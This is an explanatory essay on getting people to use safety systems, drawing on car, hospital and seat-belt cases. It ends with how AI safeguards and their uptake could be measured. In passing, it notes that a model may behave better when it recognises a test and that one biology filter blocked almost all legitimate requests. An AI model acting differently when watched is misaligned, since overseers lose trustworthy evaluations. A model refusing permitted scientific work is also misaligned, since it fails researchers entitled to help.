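If people ignore or switch off a system that would protect them well, those responsible for it can try to get them to use it before settling for a weaker one. Coaching helped clinicians in Kenya heed more warnings, though the effect faded among the least engaged. Designers can also make the system less annoying, turn it on by default, ask people who refuse it for a reason, or prevent them from refusing. Governments can fine people who don't use it.

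### Less annoying, and harder to turn off

Drivers can turn off many of the safety systems in modern cars. One is lane departure warning, which alerts the driver when the car drifts out of its lane without signalling. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, checked 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Drivers had left the lane warning on in 51 percent of them, compared with 90 percent or more for other crash-avoidance systems, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*.

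Lane warnings go off much more often in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without signalling. Beeping also annoys drivers more than a vibrating seat or steering wheel does.

Use has since risen a great deal. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a second check of 2,384 cars in 2023, in which drivers had left the lane system on in 87 percent. Emergency braking was on in 93 percent of the 293 cars that let drivers turn it off and keep it off. Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers nearly always leave the lane system on, made up about two thirds of the second sample, which explains part of the increase. But use rose or stayed close to 100 percent for all four manufacturers that took part in both studies.

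Several design changes probably helped. Most manufacturers had replaced beeps with vibration, and nearly all the cars could now steer back into the lane as well as warn the driver. About half the cars had the off switch in a settings menu instead of on a button, and their lane systems were 15 percent more likely to be on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

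This is good evidence for trying to raise use first. A carmaker that had abandoned lane systems because of the 2016 figures would have underestimated how many drivers would accept them. The newer systems also do more than the old ones, so manufacturers did not have to give up protection to increase use. However, the study counted settings, not crashes, and earlier research found that lane warnings reduced the relevant crashes by only 3 to 11 percent.

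Factory settings seem to matter too. Visual speeding warnings were on in 70 percent of the cars that had them, but in only 22 percent of Mazdas. At least one Mazda model ships with these warnings off. Use was much higher among Hondas, and several Honda models ship with the warnings on. Drivers may still ignore warnings that are on by default, because a driver who never opens the settings menu may not notice a flashing icon either. Claude Code's automatic checker, now also on by default, can block a command without the user's attention, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

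Audible speed warnings were on in 14 percent of the cars that offered them. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80 percent of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30 percent would accept one at 1 or 2 miles per hour over. A manufacturer could therefore raise use by setting the alarm to go off later, but the alarm would then not sound for a driver going 8 miles per hour over the limit. Forecasters who could adjust a model's answers accepted a similar small loss of accuracy. In such cases, improving the design means choosing a weaker system.

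### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Asking people to give a reason before they dismiss a warning is slightly more forceful, but it is easy to get around. Doctors in Alabama said they picked a meaningless reason to get past allergy alerts. A hospital can instead block the order until the doctor speaks to somebody.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this. They chose a dangerous combination of drugs, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept doing so.

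In August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the new alert or to the usual phone call. When clinicians in the alert group ordered one of the drugs for a patient who was taking the other, they saw a message that the software could not process the order. They could cancel the first drug, or call the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could also get past the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did this only seven times. Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop", because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

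The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 percent of the 194 alerts. In the other group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and the response was successful in only 13.5 percent of them. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

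The alert also delayed or prevented treatment that some patients needed. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to end the trial after six months instead of the planned seven. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, because it was so sure the alert would work.

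It is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, as Strom and Schinnar acknowledge. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. If the proportion of patients whose treatment changed was the same as the proportion of alerts that changed treatment, about 23 patients avoided the combination because of the alert, while four had a treatment delayed or left out. The alert would then have been worthwhile if delaying or leaving out one treatment did less harm than about six dangerous combinations. The trial didn't measure how many patients bled, and some patients may have needed both drugs despite the risk.

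A doctor can quickly dismiss an ordinary alert that is wrong. A block makes people heed wrong alerts as well as right ones, so an error rate that was annoying can become dangerous. The two hospitals later went back to phone calls from a pharmacist, who can discuss whether the patient needs the drug.

### Cars that wouldn't start

American regulators tried blocking on a much larger scale in the 1970s. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that the government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but that few people wore them. A rule that took effect in 1972 led most carmakers to fit a light and buzzer, which drivers could turn off by leaving the belt buckled behind them. From August 1973, most new cars needed an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

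The interlock raised belt use at first. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67 percent of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, which had the interlock, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. But many motorists learned to disconnect it, and others complained to Congress, which abolished the requirement in 1974, about a year after it began. Automotive Fleet reports that a later survey found overall belt use of about 20 percent.

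The government had introduced the interlock after very little testing. In the one study it had funded, people who rented cars wore seat belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock, about 50 percent with only a buzzer and 23 percent with neither. A third said they would disconnect the system in their own car. A separate study of privately owned cars found that the buzzer had no significant effect. The results perhaps differed because people seldom tamper with a car they have rented for a few days.

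### Fines for not wearing a belt

Laws that applied to drivers did much better. New York passed the first state seat-belt law in 1984, and 42 states had one by 1992. Belt use rose from 14 to 62 percent over those eight years, though new cars with automatic belts may have contributed to the rise. The Transportation Research Board considers these laws one of the most effective ways to increase belt use.

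Enforcement seems to explain part of the effect. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, compared with 69 percent in the other states, almost all of which let police issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. Use was also about 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totaled at least $30. The states may have differed in other ways that affected belt use.

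A seat belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a car crash by about 45 percent. If people who wear belts crash as often as people who don't, belts would prevent about 6 percent of deaths when 14 percent of people wear them, and 28 percent when 62 percent do. Even a belt that saved everyone who wore it would have prevented only 14 percent of deaths at the 1984 rate of use, so the laws did more than any improvement to the belt could have.

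People who still refuse to wear a seat belt when the law requires it are more likely to speed, drink and drive, and crash. The average rate of belt use therefore overstates how much the law protects the drivers in most danger.

### A warning that comes back every morning

The European Union has tried something between a default and a block. Since July 2024, nearly all new cars have been required to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) explains that manufacturers can choose a warning, a stiffer accelerator pedal or a system that limits the car's speed. Drivers can override the system or switch it off, but it turns back on when they restart the car.

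The choice of a system that drivers can overrule reflects an old problem. More controlling versions affect speed more but are less acceptable to drivers, according to SWOV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2015). Rzeczpospolita cites an estimate that general use of speed assistance, even if drivers can override it, could eventually reduce road deaths by 20 percent. The reduction will be smaller if people who like to speed switch the system off at the start of every trip.

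Many drivers switch off speed assistance. In a British survey from January 2025, 46 percent of people whose cars had it said they turned it off at least some of the time (Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*). The UK hadn't adopted the EU rule, but most cars there used software made for both markets. Trans.info reports that the figure was 16 percent among German truck drivers, while 56 percent didn't regularly use lane keeping. The two surveys differed in their questions and drivers, and "some of the time" could mean one trip a year, so neither shows how many miles people drive without the system.

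A legal requirement doesn't make people like a system. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) surveyed almost 13,500 people across Europe. Of these, 30.7 percent switched off lane keeping, but only 12.8 percent switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The EU requires lane keeping in new cars but not adaptive cruise control, which people use because it makes driving more comfortable.

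The EU's approval test may have let inaccurate speed-assist systems onto the road. The test measures the share of the distance driven for which the system shows the right limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre. The best car showed the right limit for 98 percent of the distance but at only 90 percent of the points where the limit changed. The worst car's figures were 91 and 74 percent. On a trip with 20 limit changes, the driver would see about two errors in the best car and five in the worst. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 100 miles per hour.

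### When compulsion works

These cases suggest that people can be made to use a system if it is seldom wrong, requires little of them and has no easy substitute or off switch, and if somebody enforces its use.

| | Wrong or needless interventions | Demand on the user | Way around it | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Few | A few seconds | Ignore the law | Police and fines | Use rose from 14 to 62 percent |
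| Seat-belt interlock | Also blocked idling and short moves | A few seconds on every start | Disconnect it | The car itself | Use more than doubled, then Congress repealed it |
| Drug alert | Delayed some necessary treatment | A phone call | One accepted reason | Hospital software | Clinicians complied with 57 percent of alerts |
| EU speed assistance | Wrong at 10 to 26 percent of limit changes | Repeated warnings | Switch off on each trip | None on drivers | Many switch it off at least sometimes |

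Four cases can't show how much each condition matters. The interlock and the later laws, for example, both required people to wear seat belts, but in 1974 many Americans still doubted that belts were worth wearing. The drug alert also shows that compliance can do too much harm when the intervention is wrong, so the first condition matters for safety as well as for acceptance.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

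Some AI safeguards are already accurate and undemanding. Anthropic's second-generation weapons filters refuse so few harmless requests that most users will never notice them. Users can't switch such a filter off, so a company that adopts one doesn't need to persuade them to use it. Fable 5's original biology filter was neither accurate nor undemanding for biologists, because it blocked almost everything they asked.

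The hardest condition to meet is that users have no easy substitute. A driver who hated the interlock still had to disconnect it or buy an older car, while a chatbot user can open a competitor's website in a minute. If one company alone makes its safeguards compulsory, it may only drive some users to competitors.

A law can remove much of this problem by binding all providers, as the EU's rule on marking AI-generated content does. Such a law is also easier to enforce than a seat belt law, because regulators can inspect a few large companies instead of millions of users.

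Once people have downloaded a model, no law can recall it. Anyone who wants help with a crime has the most reason to use an unprotected model, much as the most dangerous drivers are the least likely to wear seat belts. Forcing people to use the stronger system should therefore work better against careless use than against deliberate misuse, unless the unprotected models are much less capable.

Legislators would also have to choose the right test. If a law required filters to catch a certain share of dangerous requests but didn't limit wrongful refusals, a company could comply by refusing nearly every request about viruses. Its filter would pass the test, as the speed systems did, but scientists would look for a way around it.

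If a rule annoys too many people, regulators can lose milder options too. When Congress abolished the interlock, it also barred regulators from requiring any seat-belt buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers wore belts with the short chime that replaced the interlock, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder. The eight-second limit was still in force three decades later.

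## How should a safety measure be tested when its use is uncertain?

The EU's approval test for speed assistance checks the system's accuracy, but not how many drivers leave it on or whether they slow down. A fuller evaluation would begin with the same kind of test and then follow the measure into ordinary use:

1. Test the measure alone on a fixed set of cases.
2. Run it silently on real cases and log what it would have flagged.
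3. Offer it to a random group of people and withhold it from the rest.
4. Record how many relevant cases it covers, how often people respond to it, and how often they bypass it or move to something else.
5. Have experts judge a sample of the overrides.
6. Compare the harm among everyone offered the measure with the harm among everyone else.

The steps that need the fewest resources come first, so a developer can drop a useless measure before anyone depends on it. If harm doesn't fall, records of use can show whether people ignored the measure or followed it without benefit.

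A silent run, like the shadow mode in Penda's clinics, shows how many alarms staff would receive and how many would be true, but not how staff would respond. Researchers can also run the measure silently for the control group during the trial and compare only the cases in which it raised an alarm or would have raised one. This removes many cases that the measure could not have affected. But if people learn from the alarms and cause fewer of them, as Penda's clinicians seem to have done, the flagged cases in the two groups are no longer alike.

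### Everyone offered the tool, or only its users?

Suppose researchers randomly divide 30,000 people into three equal groups. They offer one group tool A, another tool B and the third nothing, and count how many people in each group have an incident, such as a harmful mistake at work.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 0 | 3,000 (30%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| People who have an incident | 1,000 (10%) | 880 (8.8%) | 800 (8.0%) |
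| Reduction among everyone offered it | – | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Estimated reduction among users | – | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |

The third row is the intention-to-treat result, since it covers everyone offered the tool. The last row comes from a simple formula:

effect among users = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

For tool A, this is 1.2 ÷ 0.30 = 4.0 points. A helps each user more, but B prevents more incidents in total, 200 compared with 120. An employer who can't change how many people use the tools should offer B, while a person choosing a tool for their own work might prefer A. If the employer could get more than half of the staff to use A, and the new users benefited as much as existing users, A would prevent more incidents than B.

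Comparing A's users with the people in the same group who didn't use it can overstate A's effect, because careful people may be more likely to use a safety tool. Suppose that 6 percent of A's users would have had an incident without it and 2 percent have one with it. The other 7,000 people must then have an incident rate of about 11.7 percent to make up the total of 880. From this comparison, A would appear to prevent incidents for almost 10 in 100 users, when it actually prevents them for 4 in 100.

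The formula avoids this bias, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The offer affects incidents only by getting people to use the tool. If training for tool A made people more careful even when they never opened it, and this prevented 30 of the 120 incidents, the effect among users would be 3 points instead of 4.
- The offer doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the tool.
- Offering the tool to one person doesn't change what happens to another.

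If 10 percent of the control group used tool A anyway, the difference in use would shrink to 20 percentage points, and the same fall in incidents would imply an effect of 6 points (1.2 ÷ 0.20). The estimate applies only to people who used the tool because of the offer. Those who refused the offer might benefit more or less.

The estimate for users is less certain than the one for everyone offered the tool. Even with 10,000 people per group, the data would be compatible with an effect of about 1.3 to 6.7 points among A's users and 1.5 to 3.5 points among B's. Chance could easily explain A's apparent lead among users. B's lead among everyone offered a tool is more certain, though only just statistically significant.

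### Why low use makes a trial expensive

Low use made the public defenders' software hard to test, because the number of people a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. At 30 percent use, the effect among everyone offered a tool is 0.3 times what it would be at full use, so the trial needs about eleven times as many people (1 ÷ 0.3²). At 80 percent use, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

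If everyone used tool A and benefited equally, it would reduce incidents from 10 to 6 percent. A trial would need about 720 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this reduction. If only 30 percent used the tool, incidents would fall only to 8.8 percent, and the trial would need about 9,300 people per group, nearly 13 times as many. This is slightly more than the 11 times expected if the required size grows with the inverse square of the share who use the tool, because a rate of 8.8 percent varies more by chance than a rate of 6 percent.

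Leaving the non-users out of the analysis wouldn't solve the problem, since it would bring back the bias towards careful people. A short pilot that measures use would be more helpful. If few people use the tool in the pilot, the researchers can fix what discourages its use or plan a larger trial, instead of finding out at the end of the trial that they can't tell whether the tool worked.

### Randomise the cases or the people who decide them?

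Many trials of decision aids randomise cases, so the same judge might see a risk score for one defendant and not for the next. This makes good use of a small number of judges, but it assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't change how the judge decides another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this assumption is often unrealistic. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees the score only half the time may mostly ignore it.

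In one of their models, a judge becomes more willing to follow the tool as the share of earlier cases in which it appeared rises. Suppose a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it 50 percent of the time when the tool appears in half of cases, and 80 percent of the time when it appears in all of them. Suppose also that in 10 percent of all cases, the tool recommends detention where the judge would have chosen release. A trial that shows the tool in a random half of cases would measure a 5 percentage point increase in detention, while full adoption would raise detention by 8 points.

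The bias can also go the other way. If judges have time for only a few high-risk warnings, showing them half of the warnings lets them give each one more attention, so the trial will overestimate the tool's effect at full scale.

Raji and Liu tested these ideas with data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They simulated extra judges and varied how often each saw the scores. This changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but changed it little for white men. The simulated judges followed the rules that Raji and Liu proposed, so the results show how large the bias could be but not whether real judges behave this way.

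The remedy is to randomise the people who make the decisions, as Penda did with its clinicians. This usually requires more cases, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees 100 patients, and differences between clinicians account for 2 percent of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individual patients (1 + 99 × 0.02). Where colleagues share advice or workarounds, researchers may have to randomise whole clinics or offices.

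### Separate measures of use in an opioid trial

The DEMONSTRATE study in Florida is a good model for recording use. It tests an alert for patients at risk of overdosing on opioid painkillers, as Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*. The alert appears when a clinician at one of 13 primary care clinics signs an opioid prescription for a high-risk patient. If the patient's record shows no recent order for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the alert recommends one.

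The protocol separates three aspects of use:

- Penetration, or reach, includes the share of high-risk patients for whom the alert appeared and the share of clinicians who saw it.
- Adoption includes the share of alerts that led to a naloxone order. The researchers also count how often clinicians selected naloxone but never signed the order.
- Appropriateness covers whether clinicians found the alert relevant, judged by their reasons for overriding it and any comments they typed.

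These measures can show why the number of naloxone orders is low, which the count alone cannot. The alert may have seldom appeared, or clinicians may have dismissed it. Many of those dismissals might be right because the patients already had naloxone.

The measure of appropriateness is the weakest because it relies on the clinicians' own explanations, which can be as meaningless as those the Alabama doctors gave. Outside experts should instead review a random sample of overrides without knowing what happened to the patients, since an override looks worse when the reviewer knows the patient was harmed. They should also review some accepted recommendations to look for over-reliance. The sample doesn't need to be huge. If reviewers judge 30 of 100 overrides to be mistakes, the true share is probably between about 20 and 40 percent.

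DEMONSTRATE is a less useful example of how to measure harm. A patient counts as a success if any one of six favourable outcomes occurs, including not having an overdose. Hong and colleagues expect about one in 333 flagged patients to overdose within three months, so nearly all of them would count as successes even if the alert had no effect. The researchers also plan to analyse the six outcomes separately, which should be more informative.

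The study has no randomised control group either, because the clinics' leaders wanted to introduce the alert everywhere at once. It compares patients before and after the change, but US overdose deaths had already fallen by almost 27 percent in 2024 and might have kept falling without the alert. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confidently attribute changes to the alert. They intend the study to prepare for a larger randomised trial, and its figures on use should help them decide how large that trial must be.

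### What AI safety reports measure

AI developers' safety reports mostly cover the early steps of this sequence. Much of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests of the model, including attempts to get around its safeguards. In one test that comes close to a silent run, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

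Such a simulation is closer to real work than a fixed list of questions. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the simulation can't show whether anybody would act on the flags.

Real use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) describes using a reasoning model to look for such failures in how users respond. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests.

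Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that tests of a model can't establish how it will behave in deployment. They want developers to state what kind of evidence supports each claim. A test might concern the model's training, its answers to fixed questions, its conduct over a whole conversation, or its behaviour in a workplace with rules and supervisors. They propose replacing a single score with an "alignment profile" that covers these levels and names the deployed versions the evidence applies to.

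Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that companies already track real use closely. They argue that figures such as clicks and retention measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. This is a good argument, and it also applies to safeguards, since a filter that never blocks anything wouldn't reduce retention. But their profile mainly describes how the system behaves, so a developer would still have to add data on how many people turn a safeguard off or switch to another product.

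### Do benchmark developers know who uses their tests?

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and industry. The developers wanted people to use benchmarks to track progress and compare models, and one hoped they would help hold companies accountable. But they often didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had published. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, yet still wasn't sure whether other developers had adopted it.

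The interviewees in industry relied on internal evaluations, not published benchmarks, for their own companies' safety decisions. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The interviewees could keep adapting them as they learned more. Only one of the five developers regularly updated a published benchmark. Another had planned to but lost the incentive, partly because they received no feedback.

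The interviews suggest that a benchmark can become less relevant without its developer finding out. However, the researchers interviewed only five people, whom they found mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the sample can't represent the whole field. Li and colleagues recommend that companies publicly describe their internal evaluations, and that a body such as NIST, the US standards institute, collect information on which benchmarks people use.

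### What benchmarks are still good for

A developer can't measure the use of a safeguard that still exists only in the laboratory. Benchmarks are also much faster than trials. A company with ten versions of a filter can benchmark them in a day and choose two for a trial that takes months.

Benchmarks are most valuable when the danger is rare. Suppose that one conversation in a million leads to serious harm and a filter halves the risk. A randomised trial would need about 47 million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark can test the filter on 1,000 dangerous requests in an afternoon. It won't show whether attackers would get around the filter, but waiting for enough cases of serious harm to measure the filter's effect would be far worse.

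A company can't responsibly turn off its weapons filter for a random half of users, but it could compare two versions that both meet a minimum standard. For an optional safeguard, it could randomly choose some users to receive a reminder to switch it on. If the reminder raised use by 10 percentage points and reduced the incident rate by 0.4 percentage points, the estimated reduction among users who switched it on because of the reminder would be 4 percentage points (0.4 divided by 0.10).

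### Five figures a developer could publish

Developers could add a short record of use to their benchmark results. Readers would learn something from each figure in the table that they can't learn from a test score, but a company could also improve each figure without making anybody safer.

| Figure | What to count | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of traffic the safeguard checks, for each product and model | Add a lot of harmless traffic |
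| Switching off | Share of users and sessions with the safeguard off | Hide the off switch |
| Wrongful blocks | Share of harmless requests blocked, by field of work | Give a weaker answer and count only refusals |
| Departures | Extra users who leave or use the product less, compared with a random group without the safeguard | Count only closed accounts |
| Harm | Serious incidents among everyone offered the safeguard, including those who left | Look less hard for incidents |

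Some of these figures already exist. For example, Anthropic has published how many Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of monitoring so that people can step in before an incident escalates. For a system like this, coverage would include the share of training runs and evaluations that the company monitors.

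Harm is the most important thing to measure and the hardest, because a company can't see what people do after they leave. Suppose a group of users would cause 1,000 incidents without a filter. The filter prevents 100, and the people responsible for another 300 move to an unprotected product and cause them there. The company will log 600 incidents, a reduction of 40 percent, although the filter has prevented only 10 percent. To find the other 300, researchers would have to follow a sample of users across products, perhaps by paying volunteers to share their records.

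### How use figures could mislead

One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. This would also happen to usage figures. For example, a company whose filter checks 80 million of 100 million chatbot conversations has 80 percent coverage. If it also runs the filter on 900 million automatic spelling corrections, it can report 98 percent coverage even though the same 20 million conversations are still unchecked.

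A hospital could also easily raise response rates by silencing every alert that doctors tend to ignore, including the true ones, or by making acceptance the default, so that a hurried click counts as agreement. The Florida alert selects naloxone by default when the record shows no recent order, so it matters that the researchers count orders nobody signed.

That trial also gives clinicians a reason, surely unintended, to enter false information. Choosing "Patient has naloxone" silences the alert for a year, while "Patient not present/not the right time" silences it for only a week. In the study, the first answer also counts as evidence that the patient has naloxone, one of six favourable outcomes. A busy clinician could therefore silence the alert and improve the trial's results with the same false answer. Phoning a sample of patients to ask whether they have naloxone would show how often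 this happens.

Companies could make the figures harder to manipulate by defining them before a trial begins and letting outside auditors check the logs. Auditors could also plant dangerous requests or commands, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, to see whether the safeguard and the people using it catch them. A report should give the lowest coverage of any product or model as well as the average, because attackers look for the worst gap. A company may have good reason to keep a gap's exact location secret until the gap is closed, but it can still show an auditor the full figures.
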